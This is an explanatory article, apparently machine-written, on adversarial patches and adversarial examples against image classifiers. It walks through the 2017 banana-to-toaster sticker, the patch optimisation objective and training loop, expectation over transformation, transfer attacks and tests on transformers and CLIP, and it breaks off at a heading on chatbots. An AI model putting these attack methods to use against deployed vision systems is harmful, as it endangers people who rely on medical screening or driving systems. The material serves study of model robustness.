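# Adversarial patches and absurd image-classifier errors: how a banana becomes a toaster

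## How an image classifier picks a label, and what can go wrong

An image classifier is a program that assigns one label from a fixed list to a whole picture. In 2017, a group at Google photographed a banana and a notebook on a table and ran the photograph through VGG16, a well-known classifier. VGG16 returned "banana" with 97% confidence. The group then put a small printed sticker on the table and took another photograph. The banana was still in plain view, but VGG16 returned "toaster" with 99% confidence. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) published both photographs in *Adversarial Patch* and included the sticker in an appendix so that readers could try it.

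No person would call the second photograph a toaster. Researchers have studied errors like this since 2013, partly because similar programs screen medical scans and help cars detect pedestrians. Following a picture through the classifier helps explain how such an error is possible.

### From pixels to a percentage

A digital colour picture stores three numbers for every pixel, each recording a brightness between 0 and 255, so a picture of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers. The classifier is a long calculation that turns this list into one score per label.

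The calculation runs in layers, as Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018) explain for radiologists in *Convolutional neural networks*. An early layer slides a small grid of numbers, typically 3 by 3, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the grid by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. One grid gives high results on horizontal edges, another on vertical ones. Later layers do the same to the results of earlier layers, and so respond to more and more complex patterns. Between these layers, a rule called the "rectified linear unit", or ReLU, replaces every negative result with zero. The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each label. VGG16 learned its labels from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs sorted into 1,000 labels, so it produces 1,000 logits.

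Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A formula called the softmax turns them into percentages. If there are $K$ labels with logits $z_1$ to $z_K$, then the share of label $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. Every share is positive and together they make 100%. The classifier's answer is the label with the largest share, and that share is its confidence.

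If the only labels were "banana" and "toaster", the formula would simplify to $p = 1/(1 + e^{-d})$, where $p$ is the probability of "banana" and $d$ is the banana logit minus the toaster logit. When the logits are equal, each label gets 50%. Solving for the difference gives $d = \ln(p/(1-p))$, which is about 3.5 for a 97% banana and about −4.6 for a 99% toaster. The sticker therefore shifted the difference by about 8, taking the odds from 32 to 1 for banana to 99 to 1 for toaster. With all 1,000 labels, the shift is at least this large, because "toaster" had at most the remaining 3% in the first photograph and "banana" had at most 1% in the second.

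Nobody writes the numbers in the layers (the weights) by hand. Training sets them. The training program runs labelled photographs through the network and computes a loss, a number that is large when the answer is bad. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the confidence in the correct label: for a photograph of a banana, 97% "banana" costs 0.03 and 3% "banana" costs 3.5. Next the program computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Then it moves each weight $w$ a small step the other way:

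$$w := w - \alpha \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\alpha$ sets the step size. This is gradient descent, and training repeats it over many batches of photographs.

An attacker can use the same calculus to hold the weights still and compute the gradient for each pixel, which shows which way to nudge that pixel to make a chosen label more likely. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that many tiny nudges can add up to a large change. The simplest possible classifier multiplies each of the 196,608 numbers by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and every number shifts by 0.007 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 14, which is more than the sticker achieved. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score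 by about 0.03. A real network is not one big sum, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argue that it behaves enough like one, because engineers choose nearly linear components to make training easy.

### What the percentage leaves out

Softmax calculates percentages from the logits alone, without checking whether the label is correct. Dividing all of VGG16's logits by two would leave their ranking unchanged, and therefore every label and the accuracy too, but (with two labels) the banana's score would fall from 97% to 85%. The percentage depends on the scale of the logits, and training encourages a larger scale. Even after a network labels nearly all its training photographs correctly, widening the gap between the correct label's logit and the others can still lower the loss.

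In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared classifiers' confidence with their accuracy. A classifier is calibrated if the two match, so that out of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, 80 are correct. On a collection of small pictures with 100 labels, a five-layer network of a 1998 design was close to calibrated. A 110-layer network from 2016 was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

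That finding no longer holds for all neural networks, though it is often repeated as if it did. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older designs with three newer ones and found the newer ones underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, was right 86.2% of the time, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by 9.4 percentage points on average, mostly because it was too low. The Vision Transformer, an older network, was right 81.8% of the time, with an average gap of 3.8 points. On corrupted or unusually hard pictures, the older designs became extremely overconfident, while the newer ones stayed roughly calibrated or became slightly overconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a well-chosen number, cut ConvNeXt's gap to 1.6 points on ordinary photographs, but it worsened the calibration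 of EVA, another newer network, on heavily corrupted pictures.

Even if a classifier were perfectly calibrated, its confidence would match its accuracy only on average, over a certain kind of picture. Its confidence could still be misleading on a picture that somebody chose or made because the classifier gets it wrong.

### The discoveries of 2013 and 2014

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched by computer for the smallest change to a picture that would produce a chosen wrong label. The search succeeded on every picture they tried. AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, correctly labelled a row of unrelated photographs, but after the changes it labelled them all "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps, and hardly anyone could see it. Random noise is far less damaging. On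 handwritten digits, noise that made the digits almost unreadable still left a network right 51% of the time, while tailored changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero. The US standards agency NIST (2025) credits Battista Biggio and colleagues with independently discovering such attacks in the same year, and traces attacks on simpler programs, such as spam filters, back to 2004. Goodfellow and his co-authors then replaced the slow search with a single gradient step. They started with a photograph that the network GoogLeNet labelled "panda" at 57.7%, and shifted each number by about the smallest amount an ordinary picture file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" at 99.3%, according to the caption of the pictures reprinted in *Convolutional neural networks*. By the arithmetic above, that is a swing of at least 5.

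*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes a program that generated pictures from scratch. It made random mutations, ran the results through AlexNet, kept the highest-scoring picture for each of the 1,000 labels, and repeated the process from those. When it mutated individual pixels, the pictures looked like television static and the median confidence was only about 22%, although static for 45 of the labels reached 99%. When it mutated formulas that draw regular patterns, the median rose to 88% after 5,000 rounds, similar to AlexNet's confidence on real photographs. People could not recognise these patterns, but they shared some features with the objects AlexNet labelled them as. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Nguyen and his co-authors had hoped for recognisable pictures. AlexNet was a weak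 classifier by later standards, with an error rate of about 43% on ordinary test photographs.

### Attackers and their targets

Szegedy and colleagues introduced the field's main term, "adversarial example", which means an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong answer. An adversarial patch, such as the toaster sticker, is a visible pattern that covers one part of the picture and is computed to change the model's answer. The sticker was a targeted attack because its makers wanted one specific label, "toaster". An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, which is generally easier to get. Researchers report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the intended result, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether the attack was targeted.

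What the attacker knows also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly. Few outsiders have that much access to a commercial product, and NIST says the main reason to study these attacks is to understand the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the model and can at most submit images and read its answers. NIST reports that recent methods that rely on such queries typically need fewer than 1,000 of them.

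Another black-box method is to compute the attack on a model the attacker does have, then use it on the target. This relies on transfer, which means that an attack computed on one model also succeeds against another. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer on networks that read handwritten digits. They trained two networks on separate halves of the data and altered digits until the first network got all of them wrong. The second network misread only 5.9% of them. When the same changes were amplified by more than half, it misread 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of equal strength. Transfer is therefore partial, and it usually requires a bigger change to the image.

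Unlike a classifier, an object detector draws boxes around several objects in an image and labels each one, so it could report both a banana and a toaster. Brown and colleagues expected a detector to draw a "toaster" box around their sticker and leave the other boxes unchanged. NIST notes that making an object vanish from a detector's output is harder than changing a classifier's label, because the attacker has to defeat many overlapping boxes of different sizes.

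A vision-language model takes both pictures and text as input, and many can describe a picture or answer questions about it. CLIP, an early one from OpenAI, scores how well a picture fits any written description, so its user can supply the list of labels. Altered pictures can still fool it. *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* describes a picture of an airplane that was altered until CLIP matched it to "deer". The altered picture also matched a much longer description of a forest animal with antlers, although the alteration had not targeted that description.

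### Three sources of an absurd label

People sometimes design an input to mislead a classifier, as with the sticker and the panda. The resulting errors are weak evidence of how often a classifier fails in ordinary use. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that such inputs are so improbable that they almost never appear in a test set, and that one nevertheless lies very close to nearly every picture.

Other absurd labels come from photographs that are unusual, perhaps because of an odd angle or an unfamiliar background. Nobody is trying to fool the classifier, and the correct label is on its list. All six networks that Hekler and colleagues tested lost a lot of accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult real photographs.

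The last source of error is the list of labels. About 130 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels are for dogs and cats, and none means "something else". Since the shares must add up to 100%, a picture of an object that is not on the list still gets a label, and its share can be high. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this overconfidence is built into ReLU networks, the common type. Far enough from the training data, a ReLU network reduces to a straight-line formula, so the gaps between logits keep growing with distance and the softmax turns them into near-certainty. Real pictures cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data, because pixel values stop at 0 and 255, so the theorem describes a tendency more than it predicts the result for any given photograph.

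The sources of error can overlap. The abstract patterns of Nguyen and his co-authors were built to score high, but the network also had no correct label for them. To test whether the missing label was the problem, they added a 1,001st label for "fooling images", retrained the network with 9,000 of their patterns under it, and bred new patterns against the retrained network. Median confidence fell from 88% to 12%. The same remedy failed with a network that reads handwritten digits. After 15 rounds of retraining, the program was still breeding unrecognisable patterns that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

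## The laboratory experiment that turned a banana into a toaster

The tailored noise of 2013 and 2014 mostly works only on the picture it was made for. To make a classifier label a panda as a "gibbon", Goodfellow and his co-authors needed the original photograph and had to feed the altered file directly to the classifier. An attacker facing a camera can usually do neither, because the camera takes its own picture of a scene the attacker may never have seen.

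Brown and colleagues got around this by not trying to hide the change. Their patch completely replaces a small part of the picture and leaves the rest unchanged. They wanted a single pattern that would always produce their chosen label, in any scene and at different positions, sizes and angles. Someone could then compute the pattern once and post it online for anyone to print.

Earlier attacks had some of these properties. One group found noise patterns that worked on many different pictures, but the noise covered every pixel, and the group reported no tests in the physical world. Another made spectacle frames that fooled face recognition, but each pair worked for only one wearer and one viewing angle.

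Researchers disagree about how much it matters that people can see the patch, and the disagreement comes down to whether anyone is watching. In the 2017 workshop version of their paper, Brown and colleagues imagined an airport camera system that recognises weapons and laptops. A patch on a weapon might fool the system even if a person could easily see it. In a later version, they added that many classifiers run with nobody checking each picture, and that people who notice a patch may mistake it for art. Anish Athalye, an MIT graduate student who worked on camouflaged attacks, disagreed in Scientific American's *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine*. He said people would investigate a road sign that looked psychedelic, so a sign that looks normal to drivers but not to a self-driving car is scarier.

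### What the program maximises

The usual targeted attack searches for an altered picture that gives the target label the highest possible log-probability, on condition that no pixel moves by more than a small amount. Brown and colleagues dropped the condition and optimised the patch instead of the picture:

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\Big[\log \Pr\big(\hat y \mid A(p, x, t, l)\big)\Big]$$

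Here $p$ is the patch, a grid of pixel colours (not a probability, as in the softmax formula), and $\hat y$ is the target label, "toaster". The photograph $x$ comes at random from a large collection, the rotation and resizing $t$ from a chosen range, and the position $l$ from all possible positions. The operation $A$ rotates and resizes the patch by $t$ and pastes it over the photograph at $l$. $\Pr$ is the share that the softmax gives to "toaster" for the resulting picture. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all these random draws, and "arg max" means the patch with the highest average, which is $p^{*}$.

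The pasting has to be simple arithmetic, so that the program can compute gradients through it. It uses a mask $m$, a second grid that is 1 where the patch lies and 0 everywhere else. If $p'$ is the patch after turning, resizing and placing, then

$$A = (1 - m)\odot x + m \odot p'$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the grids pixel by pixel. The mask can have any shape. For the toaster sticker it is a circle.

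The logarithm affects which patch scores best. Suppose one patch gets 99% "toaster" in one scene and 0.01% in another, while a second patch gets 50% in both. Their average confidence is almost the same, but the average logarithm is −4.6 for the first patch and −0.7 for the second, so the second scores far higher. A scene where the patch fails outright lowers the average more than a perfect result elsewhere can raise it, which pushes the program towards a patch that works everywhere.

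### One training step

The code that Brown and colleagues released shows how the program gets there. The patch starts as a plain grey disc. Each step then goes like this:

1. The program draws a small batch of photographs at random.
2. For each photograph, it draws a size for the patch (from a tenth of the picture's width up to the full width), an angle (up to 22.5 degrees either way) and a position that keeps the patch inside the frame.
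3. It pastes the turned and resized patch into the photograph.
4. It runs the pasted pictures through the network, reads the confidence in "toaster" and computes the usual loss as if "toaster" were the correct label, averaged over the batch.
5. It computes the gradient of the loss for every pixel of the patch and moves each one a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

Only the patch changes, never the photographs or the network's weights.

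In a sample run against the network ResNet-50, the loss began at 15.8, which corresponds to a typical "toaster" confidence of about one in eight million. By step 450 it had fallen to 3.3, or about 4% confidence. This is low for an attack because the batches include patches a tenth as wide as the picture, which cover less than 1% of its area and mostly fail. The random patch sizes also make the loss fluctuate. Against Inception v3, the loss was 0.13 at step 400 and 2.4 at step 450. Training one patch against five networks took 63 minutes in a cloud notebook.

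### Expectation over transformation

Another group, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), introduced the method of averaging over random distortions in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* and called it expectation over transformation. They wanted to fix a weakness in early adversarial examples, which tended to stop working when someone rotated or shifted the picture, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. In an example from Scientific American, a classifier labelled a doctored photograph of a cat "guacamole" when the photograph was upright and "cat" when it was turned sideways.

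Athalye and colleagues included the distortions in the optimisation. An ordinary attack maximises $\log \Pr(\hat y \mid x')$ for one altered picture $x'$. They instead maximised the average of $\log \Pr(\hat y \mid t(x'))$ over a range of transformations $t$, while keeping the average visible difference from the original small. The program can't compute that average exactly, because there are infinitely many transformations, so at each step it draws a new random sample of them and follows the sample's gradient, which points in the right direction on average.

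To test the method, the researchers took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, chose a random wrong label for each, and altered the photographs to make Inception v3 return those labels. They then distorted each altered photograph in 1,000 random ways, changing its size, angle, brightness and position, and adding noise. On average, Inception v3 returned the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of the distorted versions and the correct label for 0.9%. It labelled the original photographs correctly 70% of the time under the same distortions, so the distortions alone caused far fewer errors.

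Athalye and colleagues point out that the method is not guaranteed to work outside the range of transformations the attacker chose, and that a wider range generally requires a more visible change. Brown and colleagues could accept a visible change because they had dropped the requirement that the patch resemble anything, but they still had to choose a range. Their program never turned the patch by more than 22.5 degrees, and in the caption to their printable sticker they recommend keeping it within 20 degrees of upright. They list only position, size and rotation among the random changes, while Athalye and colleagues also varied the brightness. Brown and colleagues write that an attacker need not know the lighting conditions in advance, but this claim rests on their demonstration with the printed sticker, since the training procedure they describe did not vary the light.

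### Five networks and a photograph of a toaster

The main experiment was digital. The program pasted patches into image files, and no printer or camera took part. The targets were five ImageNet classifiers: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. Brown and colleagues compared four things that one might paste into a picture:

- a patch trained on one network and tested on that network (white-box, single model)
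- a patch trained on all five networks together, with its success averaged over the five (white-box, ensemble)
- a patch trained on four networks and tested on the fifth (black-box)
- an ordinary photograph of a toaster (the control).

For each patch size, the researchers pasted the patch at a random position in each of 400 randomly chosen test pictures and counted how often the top label was "toaster". The released code tests 18 sizes, from 1% to 50% of the picture's area. With 400 pictures, chance can move a success rate of 90% by about three percentage points either way. That is precise enough for the purpose, but the measurements cover only the label "toaster".

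The control shows that a toaster's ordinary appearance accounts for little of the patch's effect. The sticker does look somewhat like a toaster, in garish colours, and Brown and colleagues admit in the workshop version that their patches sometimes resemble the target. If any picture of a toaster worked as well, "toaster" would be a fairly reasonable answer from a program allowed only one label. But the toaster photograph used as the control did much worse than the computed patches. In a sample run in the released code, a toaster photograph half as wide as the picture made "toaster" the top label of Inception v3 in only 1 of 16 pictures, though the label was among the top five in 6 of them. A computed patch of the same width did so in 15 of 16 against Xception. These samples are small and come from two different networks, and the released code trains and tests on the same handful of stand-in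 pictures because licensing kept the real ImageNet photographs out. Still, the gap is consistent with the one in the paper.

### How large the patch had to be

Brown and colleagues published their success rates as curves, without a table of numbers. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) read the curves as showing that a white-box patch had to cover about 10% of the picture to succeed about 90% of the time. The BBC's *Psychedelic toasters fool image recognition tech* also reported that the pattern worked consistently once it took up at least 10% of the scene.

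A circular sticker that covers 10% of a square picture is 36% as wide as the picture, so anyone who wants to fool a camera this way has to put the sticker close to the lens or make it big.

An independent repetition suggests that the figure is about right and may be a little high. UvA DLC Notebooks' *Tutorial 10*, from a University of Amsterdam course, trains square patches against ResNet-34, another ImageNet classifier. Its "toaster" patch succeeded 49% of the time at about 2% of the picture's area, 90% at about 5% and 99% at about 8%. This test was easier because the program varied only the patches' position, not their size or angle. The numbers are also probably too high, because the published test code pastes the patch into each picture four times, at random positions, without removing the earlier copies, so three of every four tests involve more than one patch. The tutorial is good evidence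 that the attack is easy to reproduce and that success rises steeply with patch size, but weaker evidence for any particular percentage.

The black-box results are harder to interpret. The released code trains the patch on four networks and tests it on a fifth, VGG19. A patch half as wide as the picture fooled VGG19 in 14 of 16 cases, but one of the four training networks was VGG16, which has almost the same design with three fewer layers. All five networks were also trained on the same photographs, which is one reason patches transfer well, according to the Amsterdam tutorial. In the tutorial's transfer test, a "pineapple" patch succeeded 99% of the time on ResNet-34 and 65% of the time on DenseNet-121, a network of a different design. Patches therefore transfer considerably between laboratory networks trained on the same photographs, but these results are weaker evidence about an unfamiliar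 commercial product.

### Tie-dye and a peace sign

The plain patch looks a bit like a toaster, so an alert person might guess its purpose. Brown and colleagues therefore made disguised versions. They added a penalty to the loss that grew as the patch differed more from a chosen tie-dye pattern, so training favored patches that looked like tie-dye but still scored high for "toaster". They also applied a peace-sign-shaped mask during training.

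The disguise worked, but the patch had to be larger. Karmon and colleagues read the curves as showing that a disguised patch had to cover about 35% of the picture to do as well as a plain one covering 10%. A circle covering 35% of the picture is two thirds as wide as the picture. Brown and colleagues write that the disguised patch keeps "much of its power to fool the classifier", which is true at large sizes. The disguise hides the patch's purpose from people, but they would easily notice an object that big.

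### Smaller patches that nobody has to print

Karmon and colleagues wanted to know how small a visible patch could be if it only had to work in digital images. They attacked Inception v3 with full access to its workings. Their patch measured 42 by 42 pixels in a 299 by 299 image, about 2% of the area, and they usually put it near a corner, where it was unlikely to cover the main object. Like Brown and colleagues' program, theirs raised the target label's score, but it also lowered the score of whichever label currently ranked highest.

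They made two sorts of patch. The first kept to ordinary pixel values. The second could contain any numbers at all, including ones far brighter than white or darker than black. A network will process such numbers, since it only multiplies and adds, but no printer or screen can produce them. Karmon and colleagues compare this to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye. They tested the patches meant for any picture on 100 photographs that the program had not used in training:

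| Patch covering 2% of the picture | Target label came first | Target label had at least 90% confidence | Original label lost first place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Made for one picture and one position, any numbers allowed | 91% | 79% | 98% |
| Made for any picture, any numbers allowed | 89% | 43% | 100% |
| Made for any picture, ordinary pixel values | 74% | 28% | 79% |

Moving a patch in the top row by a single pixel brought back the original label with high confidence. Training the patches on random pictures and positions fixed this, as it had for Brown and colleagues.

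Success also depended heavily on the labels. With ordinary pixel values, digitally adding the baseball patch to photographs of a banana produced an average confidence of 98% for "baseball", but the volcano patch produced only 6% for "volcano". On photographs of a hatchet, the baseball patch got 50%, and none of the other 13 patches got more than 7%. Karmon and colleagues tentatively suggest that a small square can hold the local detail that identifies a baseball but not the overall shape of a volcano. In the Amsterdam tutorial, results at the smallest patch size varied similarly, from 43% for "lipstick" to 80% for "pineapple". "Toaster" was among the harder targets there, so Brown and colleagues had not picked an especially easy label.

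Karmon and colleagues did not show that a patch covering 2% of a picture can fool a camera. They fitted their patches to one network, did not train them to withstand turning or resizing, and attempted no physical attack. Each additional requirement means a larger patch. Karmon and colleagues cite an experiment by Su and two co-authors on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, in which changing one well-chosen pixel produced some wrong label in about 70% of the pictures. The success rate fell to between 20% and 30% when the attacker wanted a particular label. A patch that has to produce a chosen label on any picture, at any position and at an angle, needs about a hundred times the share of the picture that the single pixel took up.

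Brown and colleagues think their patch works because it is more "salient" to the network than any real object, but Karmon and colleagues dispute this.

### The sticker on the table and the phone app

The banana photographs come from the last and least formal part of the work. Brown and colleagues printed the patch on a standard colour printer, put it in various real scenes, and published the pair of photographs and a video. The demonstration proves that a printed sticker can make VGG16 classify a banana as a toaster, but they give no success rate. They don't report how many photographs they took, from which distances and angles, or how many VGG16 still classified as "banana".

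The experiment was also a white-box attack, because the patch was trained on the network it was tested on. The sticker on the table was the ensemble patch, trained to raise the toaster scores of all five networks, including VGG16, which labelled the photograph.

Other groups have counted how often printed patterns work. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern computed to make classifiers label it "rifle", and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. Inception v3 labelled it "rifle" in 82 photographs, a turtle in 2 and something else in 16. *Unadversarial Examples* (2020) reports a test of printed patches designed instead to help a classifier find the correct label. The experimenters photographed a toy racing car in many poses with an ordinary phone. The network ResNet-18 labelled it correctly in 22% of the poses without a patch and in 83% with one. Computed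 patterns can therefore still work after being printed and photographed, and such counts take no special equipment. But neither figure can replace the missing count for the banana experiment, because these patterns were on the object itself, whereas the toaster sticker lay next to the banana.

Brown and colleagues also tried their sticker on a program they had not trained against, a phone app called Demitasse that recognises objects through the camera. They found "some transferability", but only when the patch filled a significant fraction of the image, more than in the banana photograph. They give no numbers for this either. They suggest this may be because they had not adjusted the patch's colours to what a printer can reproduce, as the makers of the spectacle frames had done. The unfamiliar network may have mattered just as much, but the test changed both things at once, so it cannot separate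 their effects.

This was the closest the work came to a real attack, in which the attacker has a printed sticker and no access to the model, and it was also where the sticker did worst. The paper's conclusion nonetheless describes a patch that fools classifiers "regardless of the scale or location of the patch", although the paper's own curves rise with the patch's size and the phone app responded only to a large one.

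### What the newspapers made of it

The experiment made news in January 2018. The BBC's short report, one of the better ones, included the 10% threshold and explained that a photograph of a real toaster was much less effective. But it wrongly said that the team had made the patterns "by sampling hundreds of photographs of the appliance". The training photographs are random scenes, and the toaster is only the label whose score the program raises. The sticker's toaster-like features come from the networks, which had learned from toaster photographs in ImageNet years earlier.

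Scientific American explained clearly why the patch had to stand out. Tom Brown told the magazine by e-mail that a traditional attack changes all the pixels by a small amount, while the patch changes a few pixels by a large amount. The article also claimed that the patch works "in any lighting or orientation", which the 20-degree advice under the sticker contradicts. It quoted the psychologist Gary Marcus, who thinks such tricks succeed because "the machine doesn't understand the scene as a whole". He may be right, but the toaster experiment is weak evidence for this because VGG16 has to choose one label for a table with a banana, a notebook and a sticker on it. It would have to leave most of the scene out of its answer even if it had recognised everything.

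Other coverage focused on cars. Gizmodo praised the sticker as "inconspicuous", though it was a psychedelic disc, and warned of vehicles on the highway that "can only see toasters". Uproxx ran the headline *You Can Trick Neural Networks With A Sticker, Raising Concerns About Self-Driving Cars*. Brown and colleagues had not tested any cars or driving software. Uproxx also called VGG16 Google's network, and Scientific American wrote of "the Google image-recognition system", but VGG16 came from a group at the University of Oxford. The mistake could leave readers thinking that one of Google's products had failed, when the researchers had tested none.

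None of the four reports mentioned the phone app, or that the sticker's makers had trained it on the network it fooled. Gizmodo quoted a claim from Brown and colleagues' introduction that an attacker needs no prior knowledge of the "type of classifier being attacked". The workshop version of the paper omits the phone-app result, and the later version covers it in one paragraph near the end and a caption in the appendix.

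## Laboratory tests on newer models, including chatbots that read images

The five networks that Brown and colleagues attacked date from 2014 to 2016. Many newer classifiers use a different design, the transformer, and many people now show photographs to chatbots, which have no fixed list of labels. Researchers have tested patches and other alterations on both, with results ranging from almost no effect to almost certain success. Most of this variation comes from which model they used to compute the alteration and what they counted as a success.

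### Ten ready-made patches

Computing a new patch for every classifier takes a lot of time and careful tuning. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues therefore published ten finished patches in *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) that anyone can paste onto test photographs. Each patch measures 50 by 50 pixels on a 224 by 224 picture, about 5% of the area, and is designed to make a classifier output one particular label. The labels include "banana", "cup", "sock" and "electric guitar".

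Pintor and colleagues trained each patch much like the toaster sticker, but at one fixed size and on three networks at once (AlexNet, SqueezeNet and ResNet-18). They pasted every patch into the same 5,000 test photographs and ran the resulting 50,000 pictures through 127 classifiers.

On the three networks used to train the patches, the chosen label came first in 61% of the pictures (SqueezeNet), 43% (ResNet-18) and 26% (AlexNet). It came first much less often on networks not used in the training: 11% of the pictures for Inception v3, 9% for GoogLeNet and 2% for MobileNet. The patches still reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy from 70% to 47%, and the chosen label was among its ten highest-scoring labels, out of 1,000, in 48% of the pictures.

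Any square that covers 5% of a picture may cause errors by hiding part of the object. Pintor and colleagues checked this with randomly generated patches, and found that a network's accuracy on the patched pictures closely tracked its accuracy on clean ones. The link was weaker for the computed patches, so the choice of network mattered more.

Three networks trained to withstand tailored noise gave the chosen label in at most 0.5% of the pictures, but their accuracy still fell by 13 to 16 percentage points. The most accurate of the 15 networks that Pintor and colleagues describe in detail was trained on a much larger collection of photographs and lost only 6 points. Extra photographs don't guarantee a smaller loss, however, since another network trained on a larger collection lost 23 points and gave the chosen label in 10% of the pictures.

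Four years later, Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, ran the same ten patches on ten classifiers, including two transformers, with a different set of 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Where the two teams tested the same network, their figures are close (46% and 43% for ResNet-18, for example), so the test seems repeatable. The table shows eight of the ten classifiers. The patches were trained on the first three.

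| Classifier | Correct without a patch | Correct with a patch | Chosen label, patch alone | Chosen label, patch and Gaussian noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SqueezeNet | 66.6% | 10.5% | 58.0% | 77.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 29.8% | 46.1% | 78.3% |
| AlexNet | 64.6% | 8.4% | 26.3% | 38.0% |
| VGG16 | 78.3% | 46.5% | 11.7% | 39.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 76.5% | 47.4% | 10.9% | 31.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7% | 60.9% | 7.0% | 27.7% |
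| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 85.1% | 82.7% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Swin-Tiny (transformer) | 85.7% | 83.7% | 0.7% | 8.9% |

VGG16, one of the networks used to train the toaster sticker, gave the chosen label in only 12% of these pictures.

The last column bears on Kumar and Agarwal's main claim, that the kind of noise cameras produce makes patches more effective. Their experiment cannot establish this because they tested the classifiers on clean pictures, pictures with a patch, and pictures with a patch and noise, but never on pictures with noise alone. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 30% with the patch to 3% with the patch and Gaussian noise, but these figures don't show how far noise would have lowered it without a patch.

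The rise in chosen labels is better evidence, because noise alone would probably not produce "banana" or "sock" very often. But noise also obscures the real object, so a rival label needs less support to win. The noise evidently caused errors of its own as well. On MobileNet-V2, accuracy was slightly lower with impulse noise, which severely corrupts scattered pixels, than with Gaussian noise (5.3% against 6.9%), yet the chosen label appeared less often (24% against 31%). Kumar and Agarwal also tested the patches on five object detectors, again without a noise-only control.

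### Patches computed for transformers

The 0.7% in the table makes transformers look almost immune. They do work differently from the older networks. ViT-B/16 cuts a picture into square tiles of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each tile into a list of numbers. In every layer, it updates each tile's list with a weighted average of the lists of all the tiles, and it computes the weights, called attention, from the tiles' own contents. A convolutional network such as ResNet-18 builds up its view from small neighbourhoods, whereas in ViT-B/16 two opposite corners can affect each other from the first layer. (Researchers call the tiles "patches" too, which can be confusing.)

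But the ten patches were made using three convolutional networks, the newest from 2016. The 0.7% therefore measures how well patches made for older networks transfer to a newer design, and is weak evidence of how well a transformer resists a patch made for it. Pintor and colleagues call this kind of test approximate and say that attacking the model directly would be more accurate.

Several groups have computed patches for transformers, with very different results. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) reports tests on ViT-B/16, the same network as in the table, in which the success rate rose from 6.7% to 69.6% to 97.1% as the patch got larger. Success also rose steeply with size for the toaster sticker.

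Other experiments compared transformers with convolutional networks of similar size. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) paired DeiT, a transformer, with ResNets trained in a similar way. DeiT made fewer errors than its ResNet counterpart when ordinary damage such as noise spoiled part of a picture, but significantly more when the damage was a pattern computed to mislead the model. *Patch-Fool* (2022) found the same reversal with an attack that alters single tiles of a picture. The small version of DeiT was 3 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean pictures and 19 points more accurate under faint tailored noise, but 16 points less accurate when the attack altered one tile. A transformer can therefore be stronger or weaker than an older network depending on the attack, and it looks stronger when tested with ready-made patches.

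Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, tested patches on four transformers retrained to tell pictures of people from pictures without people. The patches made the models miss between 40% and 99.97% of the people. The top figure is one of the highest for transformers, but it needs more caution because the patches measured 30% to 60% of the picture's size and could hide much of the person from a human viewer too. The models also had only two labels, so every missed person counted as a success, while a patch aimed at "toaster" has to beat 999 other labels. The comparison between the models is more informative. Of two transformers with the same layout, the one first trained on a larger ImageNet collection missed 40% of the people and the other missed 66%.

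Transfer to transformers also depends on the attack method. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared many ways of computing faint changes to a whole picture. They computed the changes on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and tested them on other models, counting any wrong label as a success. A basic method fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time but a ViT only 7.5%. One of the better methods fooled ResNet-50 97.5% of the time and the ViT 46.3%. These attacks were not patches, so the rates do not apply directly to patches, but they suggest that low transfer between the two designs is partly a weakness of the attack, and that better ready-made patches might do more harm than the ten from 2022.

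### How a chatbot takes in a picture

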